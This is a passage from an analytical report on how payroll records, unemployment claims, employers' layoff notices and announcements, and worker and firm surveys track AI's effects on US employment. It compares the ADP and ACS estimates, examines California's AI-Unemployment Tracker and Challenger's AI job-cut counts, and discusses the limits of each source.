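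Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), works around the missing occupation codes by grouping people by field of study. It finds that new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Part of the earnings loss came from graduates entering lower-paying sectors.

The fall in earnings can be consistent with the ADP data, in which starting pay for young people had no obvious relationship with exposure. If a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop because no software company is hiring, the graduate earns less, but the starting salary for programmers stays the same. The graduate's lower pay would show up in records sorted by major, but not in the figures for programmers in payroll records sorted by occupation.

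These papers are studies rather than regularly updated trackers, and the hiring statistics they use are quarterly and published with a delay. Tucker's paper was on the Census Bureau's website by May 2026, but its results ran to the second quarter of 2025. The Canaries Dashboard's data were only weeks old when it launched.

### ADP's records against the American Community Survey

The ACS records both age and occupation and is large enough to compare young workers across exposure quintiles, so it is the best available check on the size of the gap in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two sources for 2022 to 2024, using annual averages of the monthly ADP figures. They subtracted early-career employment growth in the least exposed quintile from growth in the most exposed one.

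Young people's employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations in the ADP sample and 2.2 points less in the ACS. The 95% confidence interval for the ACS estimate runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. That range includes zero, but the ADP figure is far outside it, so sampling error in the ACS can't explain the difference between the two estimates.

Differences in which workers the two sources cover don't explain it either. Most of the ADP analysis leaves out part-timers, and payroll records don't cover the self-employed. When the researchers restricted the ACS to full-time civilian employees, the gap hardly changed, from −0.022 to −0.019. The sector figures below use this restricted group.

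| Sector | Share of early-career employment, ACS | Share, ADP | Gap in ACS (95% interval) | Gap in ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 21.5% | 34.0% | −0.213 (−0.353 to −0.072) | −0.231 |
| Goods production | 19.5% | 22.9% | +0.057 (−0.023 to +0.136) | −0.037 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −0.049 (−0.142 to +0.043) | −0.109 |
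| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +0.245 (+0.104 to +0.386) | −0.074 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −0.015 (−0.141 to +0.111) | −0.080 |

The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services. Early-career employment in the sector's most exposed occupations fell by 8% in the ACS, with an interval from about 4% to 12%, and by 6% in ADP's records. Because the ACS is nationally representative, it confirms that the decline wasn't just a quirk of ADP's clients.

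In education, health and public administration, the ACS shows young people's employment growing 24.5 points more in the most exposed occupations, but ADP shows it growing 7.4 points less.

#### The sample

ADP's sample has too many young workers in the sector where the gap is largest and too few in the one where the ACS gap is positive. This imbalance explains only a little of the disagreement between the sources. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by its own employment shares gives an average of about −0.126, while using the ACS shares gives about −0.109. The calculation is rough because the sectors also differ in how many exposed jobs they have, but it suggests that correcting the industry mix would remove only about two of the eleven percentage points that separate the sources.

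ADP's records and the ACS disagree mostly about the least exposed workers. Early-career employment in the least exposed quintile grew by between 11% and 17% in each of the five sectors in ADP's records, but by 0.1% overall in the ACS. The two sources are much closer on the most exposed quintile. Its employment fell by about 2% in the ACS, and the change implied by the ADP figures is between a 2% fall and a 4% rise.

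Through 2024, a large part of ADP's gap came from rapid growth in jobs such as cleaning and warehouse work, and the national survey doesn't show that growth. One likely reason is the bias toward surviving firms in ADP's balanced sample. If surviving warehouses and cleaning companies outgrew their industries by more than surviving banks did, that bias would make ADP's gap larger than the national one. The weak employment rates that Ozimek and Goldschlag found among young people without degrees also suggest that ADP's figures for less exposed jobs are too favorable.

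#### The weights

Measuring employment growth means comparing totals between years, which a change in the ACS's weights complicates for 2024. Each respondent's weight is the number of people in the population that the respondent stands for. The Census Bureau substantially changed the population totals behind the 2024 weights, mainly because it had a better method for estimating net international migration. It advises users to compare percentages, averages and rates between years where possible, rather than totals.

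The bureau says the change is most visible in the weights of people who are not the householder, the person in whose name a home is owned or rented. Among young workers, non-householders make up 73% of the least exposed quintile and 62% of the most exposed, and the average weight fell more in the least exposed quintile.

Suppose 100 young cleaners answer the survey in 2022 and each has a weight of 150, meaning that each represents 150 people. The estimate is then 15,000 cleaners. In 2024, 104 answer, but each represents only 144 people, so the estimate is 14,976. Employment seems flat although 4% more cleaners answered the survey. The pattern is almost the same in the least exposed quintile, where growth was 0.1% with weights and 4.2% without them.

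Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also counted respondents without weights. The gap in the restricted ACS sample widened from −0.019 to −0.042. In education, health and public administration, it shrank from +0.245 to +0.112, so the new weights may explain about half of that odd result. Unweighted counts are useful as a check but are not a better estimate, because they don't correct for yearly changes in who answers the survey. Even if the unweighted counts were exactly right, about nine of the original eleven percentage points would remain unexplained.

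The researchers concede that the size of the gap "appears specific to the ADP sample" and warn against extrapolating it to the whole economy, but they consider its direction consistent across sources. The ACS evidence is good enough to support that view for office industries. For all young workers together, the ACS estimate is too close to zero to confirm the direction.

The comparison ends in 2024, and ADP's gap has since widened to about −0.205. A national survey might now show a clearer decline too. Comparing 2025 with 2024 would be a better test than extending the series from 2022, because the 2024 survey already uses the new population method, so the method would distort the change much less.

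## Unemployment claims: California's tracker

California's AI-Unemployment Tracker counts applications for unemployment benefits by how exposed each applicant's last job was to AI. State governments record everyone who applies for these benefits, whereas monthly surveys reach too few people to follow small groups of workers. The state's Employment Development Department, which runs the benefit program, launched the tracker on 25 June 2026 with the California Policy Lab, a nonpartisan research institute at the University of California.

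The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 21 May, had given the department 90 days to set up a dashboard of AI's effects on jobs in different sectors, based on unemployment insurance records. The order also directed state agencies to review research on early warning signs of job losses, recommend changes to the layoff-notice law, and examine severance pay and other support for displaced workers. The department launched the dashboard in 35 days, probably because the research was already under way, as the 2025 number on one of its grants suggests.

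The tracker can show only whether more people from AI-exposed occupations are losing their jobs and claiming benefits, which is not quite what the order asked for. The California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) explains that no existing dataset can definitively identify whether AI caused a particular job loss.

### From a claim to a count

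People who apply for benefits choose their last occupation from a standard list. Nobody verifies the choice, according to the California Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market*. The lab gives each claim two exposure scores, one for what AI could do in that occupation and one for how much people use Claude for its tasks. It sorts the claims into high, moderate and low exposure and counts them each month by region, industry, age, education, gender, and race and ethnicity. Region refers to where claimants live, so a programmer in Sacramento who worked remotely for a San Francisco company counts toward Sacramento.

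The tracker counts initial claims, which include reopened ones. Someone who returns to work for a few weeks, loses that job and resumes an earlier claim adds another claim to the total. Seasonal workers can therefore appear more than once a year, which makes the low-exposure group especially volatile.

Benefits replace up to half of a worker's previous pay for up to 26 weeks, with a cap of $450 a week. A software developer who earned $3,000 a week would get only 15% of that pay, yet many well-paid office workers still apply. In the report released with the tracker, Hyman and colleagues found that highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of initial claims in 2023–2025.

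That share was 27.8% in 2017–2019, and the researchers don't consider the increase statistically significant. Even a significant increase would be hard to interpret, because the tracker counts claims without dividing them by the number of people in each occupation. If the number of accountants in a state grows by 10% and their risk of losing their jobs stays the same, their claims also rise by about 10%.

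Anyone can download the tracker's monthly counts, which go back to January 2017, and use them to check the charts. This is an advantage over the Canaries Dashboard. The lab leaves out very small groups to protect claimants' privacy and revises earlier months as late claims come in.

### Monthly readings since the launch

The lab updates the tracker every month, usually about two weeks after the month ends. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) gives these three-month averages of claims from highly exposed occupations:

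| Data month in 2026 | Scheduled release | High exposure by what AI could do | High exposure by Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 24 July | 52,300 | 70,300 |
| July | 13 August | 52,800 | 72,500 |
| August | 17 September | 52,200 | 71,800 |
| September | 15 October | 49,900 | 65,300 |
| September, seasonally adjusted | 12 November | 50,500 | 65,800 |
| October, seasonally adjusted | 12 November | 49,800 | 64,500 |

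None of this looks like a wave of layoffs. The October figures, the latest as of early December, are 1.3% and 2.0% lower than the adjusted September figures, and the lab considers both changes normal fluctuations. November's figures are due on 17 December.

The first four rows appear not to be seasonally adjusted, so they shouldn't be read as one series with the last two. Seasonal adjustment can turn a fall into a rise. In September the unadjusted average fell by 4.4% on the first measure, while the lab reported a modest increase after adjustment.

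The averaging also makes monthly changes easy to misread. Each month, the three-month average changes by a third of the difference in claims between the new month and the one it replaces. The unadjusted average fell by 2,300 in September, which means there were about 6,900 fewer claims that month than in June. It doesn't show whether claims rose or fell from August to September.

### Graduates, the Bay Area and technology firms

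Hyman and colleagues found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations between ChatGPT's release and May 2026. Claims from the high-, moderate- and low-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel. The exceptions were graduates, the San Francisco Bay Area and two industries with many technology workers.

Among people with a bachelor's degree, claims from highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 a month in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, still about 23% above the November 2022 level. Claims from people with a master's degree or doctorate also rose and stayed elevated.

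The launch press release, the California Policy Lab's *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), instead reports that claims from people with master's degrees or doctorates rose from 13,000 a month to between 16,000 and 22,000. This is almost certainly a mistake, because workers in highly exposed occupations file about 50,000 claims a month, and people with those degrees filed only 13.7% of such claims in 2023–2025, which would be about 7,000 a month. People with bachelor's degrees filed 32.3%, or about 16,000 a month.

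To check whether exposure was behind the increase, the researchers compared graduates from highly exposed occupations with graduates from less exposed ones. They set each group's claims in November 2022 to 100, then subtracted the less exposed group's index from the highly exposed group's. The difference was persistently positive after ChatGPT's release, but Hyman and colleagues acknowledge a pre-trend, so the groups may already have been on different paths. The comparison group is also small, since only about 6% of low-exposure claims come from people with at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 46% of high-exposure claims. The method gives no margin of error because it has only one number per group per month.

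In the Bay Area, unemployment claims from workers in highly exposed occupations rose by over 50% after November 2022 and stayed high compared with the rest of the state. "Bay Area" here means San Francisco, Silicon Valley and San Benito County, but not Oakland or the rest of the East Bay. The researchers consider the comparison between exposed workers in the Bay Area and those elsewhere in California some of their best evidence, because the two groups' trends did not differ before ChatGPT.

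But in another of their charts, the average exposure of Bay Area claimants began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out and peaked in mid-2023. Hyman and colleagues accept that the early rise may have had less to do with AI, but argue that the continued high level into 2026 "indicates AI-related developments have played a role". Their evidence doesn't establish this, because a long slump in technology hiring could also keep claims high. They name that slump and high interest rates as possible causes of the increase among graduates.

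The industry figures don't support a simple AI explanation. Claims from exposed workers jumped in 2023 in both Information, which includes software publishers, and Professional Services, which includes many software developers. According to the California Policy Lab, they remained elevated in Professional Services but had returned to their earlier level in Information by the launch. According to a note in the main report, the industry data end in the second quarter of 2025, so the evidence for this recovery may be older than the launch date suggests. Finance and insurance consistently has the largest share of claims from highly exposed occupations, and in most industries that share has been fairly stable.

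The timing fits a post-pandemic correction better than a growing effect of AI, at least at first. Claims from exposed graduates peaked in July 2023, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, and have fallen since then even as AI models have improved greatly. Jeffrey Wenger, an economist at the research organization RAND, notes in Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) that the economy was still recovering from the pandemic when the claims spiked. Hyman and colleagues respond that pandemic-era causes are less convincing for 2025 and 2026. Graduates' claims have indeed stayed above their old level, but AI isn't necessarily the reason.

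*California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, is less careful. Under a heading about "no evidence of rising unemployment from AI", it says the data "does demonstrate impacts" on workers in highly exposed positions. The data show that unemployment claims rose after 2022 among some groups of these workers, but they don't establish the cause.

### The test with six layoffs

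Because the tracker was new, the researchers tested whether it could detect layoffs that employers had linked to AI. They chose six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, using company statements and press coverage to exclude cases that looked like ordinary cost-cutting. They then counted claims from each employer's former employees in the ten weeks before and after the planned layoff date given in its legally required notice.

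Before the layoffs, the six employers together accounted for about 100 claims a week. Claims rose sharply in the week of the layoffs and remained elevated, with a disproportionate number from highly exposed occupations. After subtracting the claims that normal turnover would have produced, Hyman and colleagues estimate that roughly 58% of the affected employees filed within ten weeks. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people lost their jobs and claims over the ten weeks rose from the usual 1,000 to 1,580, the extra 580 claims would give a filing rate of 58%.

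This is useful evidence that claims data respond quickly to large layoffs, including those of office workers. The lab's claim that the tracker can detect AI-related displacement is harder to accept, because the test had no comparison group. If six similar companies had laid people off after losing a major customer, claims would have risen in the same way, and many would have come from exposed occupations, because technology companies employ a lot of people in them. The test relies entirely on the employers' own explanations to link the layoffs to AI.

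Layoffs are also much easier to find when the employer and date are known. An extra 580 claims would stand out at six companies whose workers normally file 100 a week, but they are only about 1% of the state's monthly claims from highly exposed occupations. The usage-based count rose by 2,200 in July, which the lab described as within the normal range. If 58% of laid-off workers file, an increase of that size corresponds to about 3,800 extra layoffs a month. AI could therefore be eliminating thousands of Californians' jobs each month without an obvious change in the statewide total. The number could be higher still if workers at smaller firms are less likely to file than those in the six publicized layoffs.

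### People who were never hired

The biggest weakness of claims data is that they miss people who were never hired. To qualify for benefits, a person must have earned enough in previous work and lost a job through no fault of their own, which rules out most new graduates.

Weak hiring can even make unemployment claims fall. Suppose it reduces the number of young programmers employed in a state from 1,000 to 800 over four years, while employers lay off 4% of them each year. Annual layoffs fall from 40 to 32. If the same proportion of those laid off file for benefits, claims from young programmers also fall by a fifth, and a chart of those claims would seem to show an improvement.

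Some of these young people will eventually appear in the data, but in the wrong group. A computer science graduate who can't find a programming job may work in a café for a year and then lose that job. The tracker counts the graduate's claim under café work, which has low exposure to AI, even if AI was the reason nobody hired them as a programmer.

This is why California's flat statewide total is compatible with the Stanford finding that young people's employment fell in exposed occupations mainly because firms hired fewer of them. In the payroll records, young workers' departures did not rise more in exposed occupations than elsewhere, so there is little reason to expect a surge in claims. But claims would also be flat if AI had no effect on jobs, so California's result doesn't support the Stanford account over the view that AI has changed little. It is mainly evidence against a third possibility,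 that employers are already replacing large numbers of existing staff.

The tracker's results by age are also inconclusive. Hyman and colleagues found that claims from highly exposed occupations rose by similar proportions in every age group they charted, but the youngest of those groups is 25 to 35. The charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few for reliable trends, although the downloadable file includes their numbers. The comparison therefore omits almost all of the age group at the center of the Stanford research. Hyman and colleagues say they aren't surprised to see no larger increase among younger claimants, who are less likely to know about the benefits or qualify for them.

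Hyman and colleagues argue that the falling headcounts in exposed occupations found in the payroll research reflect layoffs as well as slower hiring, especially among graduates, in the Bay Area and in technology. This could be true even though total departures have fallen in the payroll records, because resignations may have fallen by more than layoffs rose. The two datasets also cover different people, since the Stanford result concerns young workers across the country and most of California's claimants are older.

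Claims miss some effects on experienced workers too. Self-employed people can't normally file, so a freelance translator whose clients switch to AI will not appear in the tracker. Someone who quickly finds another job at lower pay won't appear either. And because the tracker counts only the start of unemployment, it can't show the slower job-finding in exposed occupations that the Cleveland Fed's research identified.

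A less prominent part of the executive order may help track hiring. It requires California's Employment Development Department to summarize, twice a year through 2027, what businesses report about technology's role in their hiring and workforce decisions. Employers' answers may be unreliable, but they could cover jobs that firms decided not to fill.

### Claims in other states

No other state appears to have built a comparable tracker by December 2026, though the data for one exist. States send the US Department of Labor monthly counts of people receiving unemployment benefits, sorted into 22 broad occupational groups. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used these counts from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in each group would be claiming benefits. Unlike California's tracker, its measure accounts for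 the size of each occupation. It also covers people already receiving benefits, so it rises when unemployment lasts longer.

People in AI-exposed occupations normally have a much lower risk of claiming unemployment benefits than people in jobs such as construction. That advantage shrank sharply from early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. The risk in the most exposed occupations then leveled off while AI continued to spread.

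The shrinking advantage also followed interest rates closely. When Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates, they found no significant additional effect for the period after ChatGPT's release. This is better evidence for the interest-rate explanation than timing alone, but it isn't decisive, because interest rates and AI use both rose sharply after early 2022. With only one national interest rate, a regression may attribute the effect of one to the other.

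California, Washington and Alaska are among the few states where the risk for computer and mathematical workers increased after ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues say they can't rule out a contribution from AI in those states based on timing. California's increase is consistent with the increases in the Bay Area and the technology industries, although California is one of four states that account for most of the gaps in the federal data.

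Frank and colleagues used more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles to study the graduates whom claims data miss. Graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT was available. The hiring problem that California's tracker doesn't capture therefore seems real, but AI is unlikely to have started it.

Other states have asked employers directly about AI. According to Insurance Journal's *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow* (2026), New York added a question about it to its mass-layoff notices, and Connecticut passed a similar measure in 2026.

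## Employers' own statements: layoff notices and announcements

Two trackers use employers' own explanations for job cuts. Payroll records, surveys and unemployment claims can show who is out of work, but not whether the employer thinks AI was the reason. New York State asks about technology on its mass-layoff form, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that sells career services for laid-off workers, sorts companies' job-cut announcements by the reasons they give. In New York, no employer had blamed technology by the end of January 2026. Employers nationwide blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, according to the firm's *Challenger Report* (2026).

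### New York's checkbox

The question is on New York's WARN notice, the advance notice of a mass layoff. The federal WARN law applies to employers with 100 or more workers and requires 60 days' notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 people at one location (SHRM, *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*, 2025). New York's own law requires 90 days.

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the question in January 2025, and New York's labor department added it to the state's WARN notice form that March. According to the law firm Littler, Hochul wanted real data on how technology might affect workers. The form asks whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, National Law Review reports. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) write in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* that the checkbox is mandatory and that employers who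 tick it must select the technology, such as AI or robotic processes.

More than 160 companies had filed notices by the end of January 2026, and none had ticked the box, according to Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York*. National Law Review gave the same figures a little over a year after the change.

The question covers any automation, so these companies also denied that robots or ordinary software had contributed. That is hard to believe of all 160. If technology had contributed to 5% of the layoffs and every employer had answered accurately, the chance that none of the 160 would tick the box would be about 1 in 3,700 (0.95^160). At 2%, it would be about 4%. Either technology almost never contributes to mass layoffs in New York, or some employers aren't reporting it.

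An employer may honestly attribute layoffs to restructuring even when AI contributed to them. According to Briefly, economists say companies can take decades to reorganize fully around a new technology. For example, a manager who merges two departments three years after buying an AI system may describe the resulting layoffs as a restructuring.

The labor department created the requirement by changing its form, though TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are* calls it a new law. On 16 January 2026, Senator Cooney introduced a bill that would write disclosure into law, and it went to the labor committee. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would require employers to disclose AI or automation "as a factor in workforce reductions".

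Connecticut has followed New York in asking employers whether layoffs are related to AI, and California may change its layoff notice law too. Data from more states would cover more layoffs, but probably wouldn't improve the quality of employers' answers.

### How Challenger assigns a reason

Challenger's monthly count comes out in about the first week of the next month. The count draws on state labor departments' mass-layoff data, according to CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator that also publishes summaries of economic reports. Challenger has tracked AI as a separate reason for job cuts since 2023.

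Challenger, Gray & Christmas classifies job cuts by the reason the employer gives. Its *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) describes two cases from that month. Visa linked a 7% job cut to a drive for efficiency that would use AI to change how people work, so Challenger counted the cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting new software. The nurses' union said that AI was replacing them, but hospital leaders called this "misleading". The software's maker advertises its AI tools, but the hospital hadn't made clear which product it was using. Challenger therefore put the 12 positions under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for cuts that employers attribute to new technology while only alluding to AI.

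In the July report, the cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the total, so no cut is counted twice. If a company blames both AI and weak sales for 1,000 layoffs, someone has to choose the main reason or divide the cuts between the two.

The 54,836 AI cuts in 2025 were 4.5% of all announced cuts that year. For January to November 2026, the count is 142,393, or 21%, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). This table breaks down the 2026 count, with the figures for January to March and August to October obtained by subtraction:

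| Period in 2026 | All announced cuts | Cuts attributed to AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 217,362 | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

AI's annual share rose from 4.5% to 21% partly because federal layoffs increased the 2025 total, which lowered AI's share that year. Government bodies announced 292,294 cuts in the first seven months of 2025. Without those, AI's share that year would have been 6.0%. The number of cuts attributed to AI still rose by about 160%, so there was a real change in what employers announced.

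### One company can make a trend

The monthly figures are erratic. According to CFi.CN, the November count was more than 16 times October's, which means that employers attributed fewer than about 1,300 cuts to AI in October, or under 3% of the total. That increase is too large to reflect one month's improvement in AI's ability to replace workers. The 2025 count was also uneven, with about 31,000 cuts in October alone, more than half of the year's total, according to CME Group.

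A few large announcements can produce such swings. The November 2026 *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows consumer products companies leading all industries with 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. That month, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, led all states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Blumenfeld doesn't say how many of these cuts were Procter & Gamble's, but the company probably accounts for a large part of both figures.

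Challenger counts a multi-year reduction in full in the month it is announced, so a plan to eliminate 8,000 jobs over four years adds 8,000 to that month's total. If Procter & Gamble's plan is in the AI category, much of November's AI count is jobs that will be cut gradually until 2030, perhaps partly through retirements.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that in November consumer products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI for layoffs, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). This could be an early sign that AI is affecting jobs in more industries, but one month dominated by a few large layoff plans isn't enough to establish that.

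### Reasons to hide AI and reasons to claim it

Andy Challenger said that naming AI "can win over investors while pushing current and prospective employees away". He thinks companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively.

The Montefiore case shows why an employer might avoid attributing layoffs to AI. The union said that the hospital was replacing workers with AI, which would require management to meet with union leaders under its new contract. Investors are also unlikely to reward an employer for ticking a box on a state form, as they might for a public announcement. This difference in incentives may explain part of the gap between New York's count of zero and Challenger's count of tens of thousands.

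But the two counts cover different employers. Technology companies dominate Challenger's AI cuts, and New York accounted for fewer than 5% of all announced cuts in the first seven months of 2026. A fairer test would check whether companies that publicly blamed AI for a layoff also ticked the box on New York's form for the same layoff. If they didn't, at least one of the two statements would be misleading, though it wouldn't be clear which.

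There is some evidence that part of the growth in Challenger's AI count comes from employers using plainer wording. In 2025 the firm put 20,219 cuts in its "possibly AI" category. In the first seven months of 2026 the category contained only the 12 positions at Montefiore. If all the "possibly AI" cuts of 2025 were counted as AI cuts, that year's AI total would be 75,055, and the increase by November 2026 would be 90% instead of 160%.

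Figures for the technology industry also suggest that employers may have started to blame AI for cuts they would previously have blamed on restructuring or the economy. Between the first 11 months of 2025 and the same period of 2026, job cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while all cuts in the technology industry rose by only about 25,000. Andy Challenger said in August that AI-related cutting had been limited outside that industry. The totals would also fit if other causes of layoffs had eased while AI eliminated more jobs.

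Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor-data company Lightcast, said that the labor data did not show AI replacing workers en masse, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). This is a good argument against reading the Challenger count as evidence of mass displacement. It is less useful for judging whether a particular company told the truth, because even 20,000 genuine AI layoffs would hardly be visible in national statistics. California's test with six layoffs can't settle that question either, because it relied on the employers' own statements.

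Employers who cite AI as the reason for layoffs can also mean different things. A company may already have an AI system that does the work, it may expect to have one by the time the workers leave, or it may be cutting staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger described the third case when discussing the April figures, saying that the money for the eliminated jobs was going to AI whether or not the technology was replacing the workers (quoted in CME Group, 2026). An employer could truthfully cite AI in all three cases, but only in the first has AI already taken over the work.

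### AI cuts and total layoffs

The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI would be small compared with the number of Americans who lose their jobs each month, even if every employer told the truth. In a typical month of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.7 million layoffs and discharges. The figure for November 2026 isn't available yet because the official survey takes more than a month to appear. The monthly total probably hasn't risen much since 2025, because new applications for unemployment benefits were at their lowest level in decades in early December 2026 (Horsley and Martin, 2026, *U.S. employers cut more jobs in November than they added*).

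The 20,992 AI cuts announced in November equal about 1.2% of the 1.7 million layoffs in the official survey, and May's record of 38,579 equals about 2.3%. This comparison tends to overstate AI's share, because the survey counts layoffs that have already happened, while an announced cut may happen years later or, as CME Group notes, never happen if circumstances change.

The 75,321 cuts announced for all reasons in November equal about 4.4% of a normal month's layoffs. The Challenger count therefore misses most layoffs, and AI's share of those it misses could be very different from 28%. A restaurant that lays off four people doesn't issue a press release, and neither does a marketing agency that lets two copywriters go because a chatbot can write its ads. Layoffs this small don't require a federal WARN notice either.

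Layoff notices and announcements also miss attrition, because a company that uses AI instead of replacing people who leave can shrink without issuing either. Challenger's count may include open positions and canceled hiring plans, but only if the employer announces them. This gap is serious because, in the payroll records, the decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed jobs comes mainly from weaker hiring.

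Announced AI cuts cannot be directly compared with the change in employment in the monthly jobs report. American employers had 6,000 fewer jobs in November than in October, while unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The 6,000 is the difference between millions of hires and millions of departures, and many of the jobs in November's announcements still existed at the end of the month. The figures therefore do not show that employment would have grown by 15,000 without the 20,992 announced AI cuts.

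### The federal reporting bill

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require large employers to report AI's effects on jobs, including the jobs they decided not to fill. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it on 5 November 2025. It went to the Senate committee that handles health, education and labor.

Publicly traded companies and most federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor every quarter, and officials would decide how to include privately held companies. According to Briefly's *Senators want companies to report AI layoffs amid job cuts*, the reports would cover four things:

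- jobs that employers eliminated because of automation
- people they hired because of AI
- positions they left unfilled because of AI
- workers they retrained because of AI

Reports would be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to Briefly's *Hawley and Warner Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring AI Job Impact Reporting*. The department would compile the data and publish a report for Congress and the public.

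Hawley argues that Americans need an accurate understanding of AI's effect on the workforce. He said in a statement from the Office of Sen. Warner (2025) that AI was already replacing workers, and he cited projections of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. The case for collecting the data doesn't depend on that forecast, because regular reports could also help show if AI has little effect.

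The bill would improve on existing trackers by including hires and unfilled positions. Challenger's AI count covers only cuts, so it can't show whether the companies that blame AI for layoffs are also hiring because of it. Mandatory reports would also cover companies that currently say nothing.

Urwin (2025), in *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*, mentions that the bill could conflict with the Trump administration's support for AI. A more basic problem is that employers may not know the cause they would have to report. Suppose a bank has 50 vacancies for analysts and fills only 30 after buying an AI system, in a year when its profits also fall. To report how many of the 20 unfilled positions are due to AI, it would have to know how many analysts it would have hired without the system. Banks in this position could answer 0 or 20 in good faith.

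New York's experience suggests that many employers would report zero. Andy Challenger expects companies to become more careful about their announcements as regulation takes shape, which would make AI's effects harder to track. The bill could then make voluntary announcements less informative without producing reliable reports to replace them. Asking employers for facts they can check, such as how many analysts they employ and whether those analysts use AI, would leave researchers to judge whether AI caused the job losses.

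The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. National Law Review's *California Puts AI's Workforce Impact on the Radar* (2026) mentions another federal tracking bill from June 2026.

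## Surveys of workers and firms: who says they use AI

Surveys are a direct way to find out who uses AI. Payroll records and unemployment claims don't show this, and only some employers mention AI when they cut jobs. But survey results vary widely. Recent American figures range from 25% of businesses using AI to 78% of the workforce being employed at businesses that do.

### The Adoption Monitor

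The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), the page behind Stanford's Adoption Monitor, draws on four surveys of individuals and one of firms, all by other researchers. The lab updates the page as new results come out, most recently on 18 November 2026, but each figure is only as recent as the survey it comes from.

Three of the four surveys of individuals come from the polling company Gallup, the Pew Research Center, and the economist Jonathan Hartley with three co-authors. The fourth is the Real-Time Population Survey, whose latest results are in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026).

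| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | How often | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Employed US adults | Any use of AI in their role | Quarterly | 52% (May 2026) |
| Bick and colleagues | US adults aged 18 to 64 | Using generative AI for their job | Quarterly | 45% of workers (May 2026) |
| Hartley and co-authors | US workers | Using generative AI at work | Repeated | Falling (December 2025) |
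| Pew | US adults | Having used ChatGPT | Occasional | 34% (June 2025) |

Gallup's May survey had 22,573 respondents, according to a compilation by the software company HatchWorks. Bick and colleagues get about 5,000 responses a quarter from a paid online panel and weight them to match the Current Population Survey. They ask, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" Adding people who use it only outside work raises adoption to 62% of adults, the Stanford lab's figure for overall use. Pew's figure is the least useful for studying jobs because it includes people who have used ChatGPT only at home.

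For firms, the Monitor relies on *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Executives ticked which technologies their firms used, from a list that included text generation, machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. On average, 69% of firms used at least one, but only 41% used language models to generate text.

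Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the survey twice a year. The summer 2026 round added Canada, Mexico and South Africa and covered nearly 9,000 executives. In that round, 78% of firms used AI, but the different mix of countries makes this figure hard to compare with the earlier 69%.

### Why one survey shows use at work falling

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that AI use at work has fallen in Hartley's survey, while surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues show it rising towards 50%. The lab doesn't explain why the surveys disagree.

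Surveys can find different levels of adoption because their questions are worded differently. Gallup asks about AI in general, not just generative AI, so its rate should be higher than that of Bick and colleagues. But if each survey keeps the same wording over time, this difference shouldn't make one series fall while another rises.

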